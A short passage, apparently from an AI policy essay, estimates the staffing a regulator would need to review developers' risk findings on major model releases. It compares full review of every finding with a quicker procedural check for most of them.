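The scheme would also be expensive, though less so than reviewing everything. Suppose ten developers each release three major models a year, and each release requires findings on five kinds of risk, for a total of 150 findings. If each finding took four person-months to review, as Google DeepMind's scheming case did, the regulator would need 50 full-time reviewers. If it could accept 100 of the findings after a two-week check of the procedure and fully review only the rest, it would need about 21. These figures cover only reading and questioning the developers' arguments, so the regulator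 would need more people to run its own tests.
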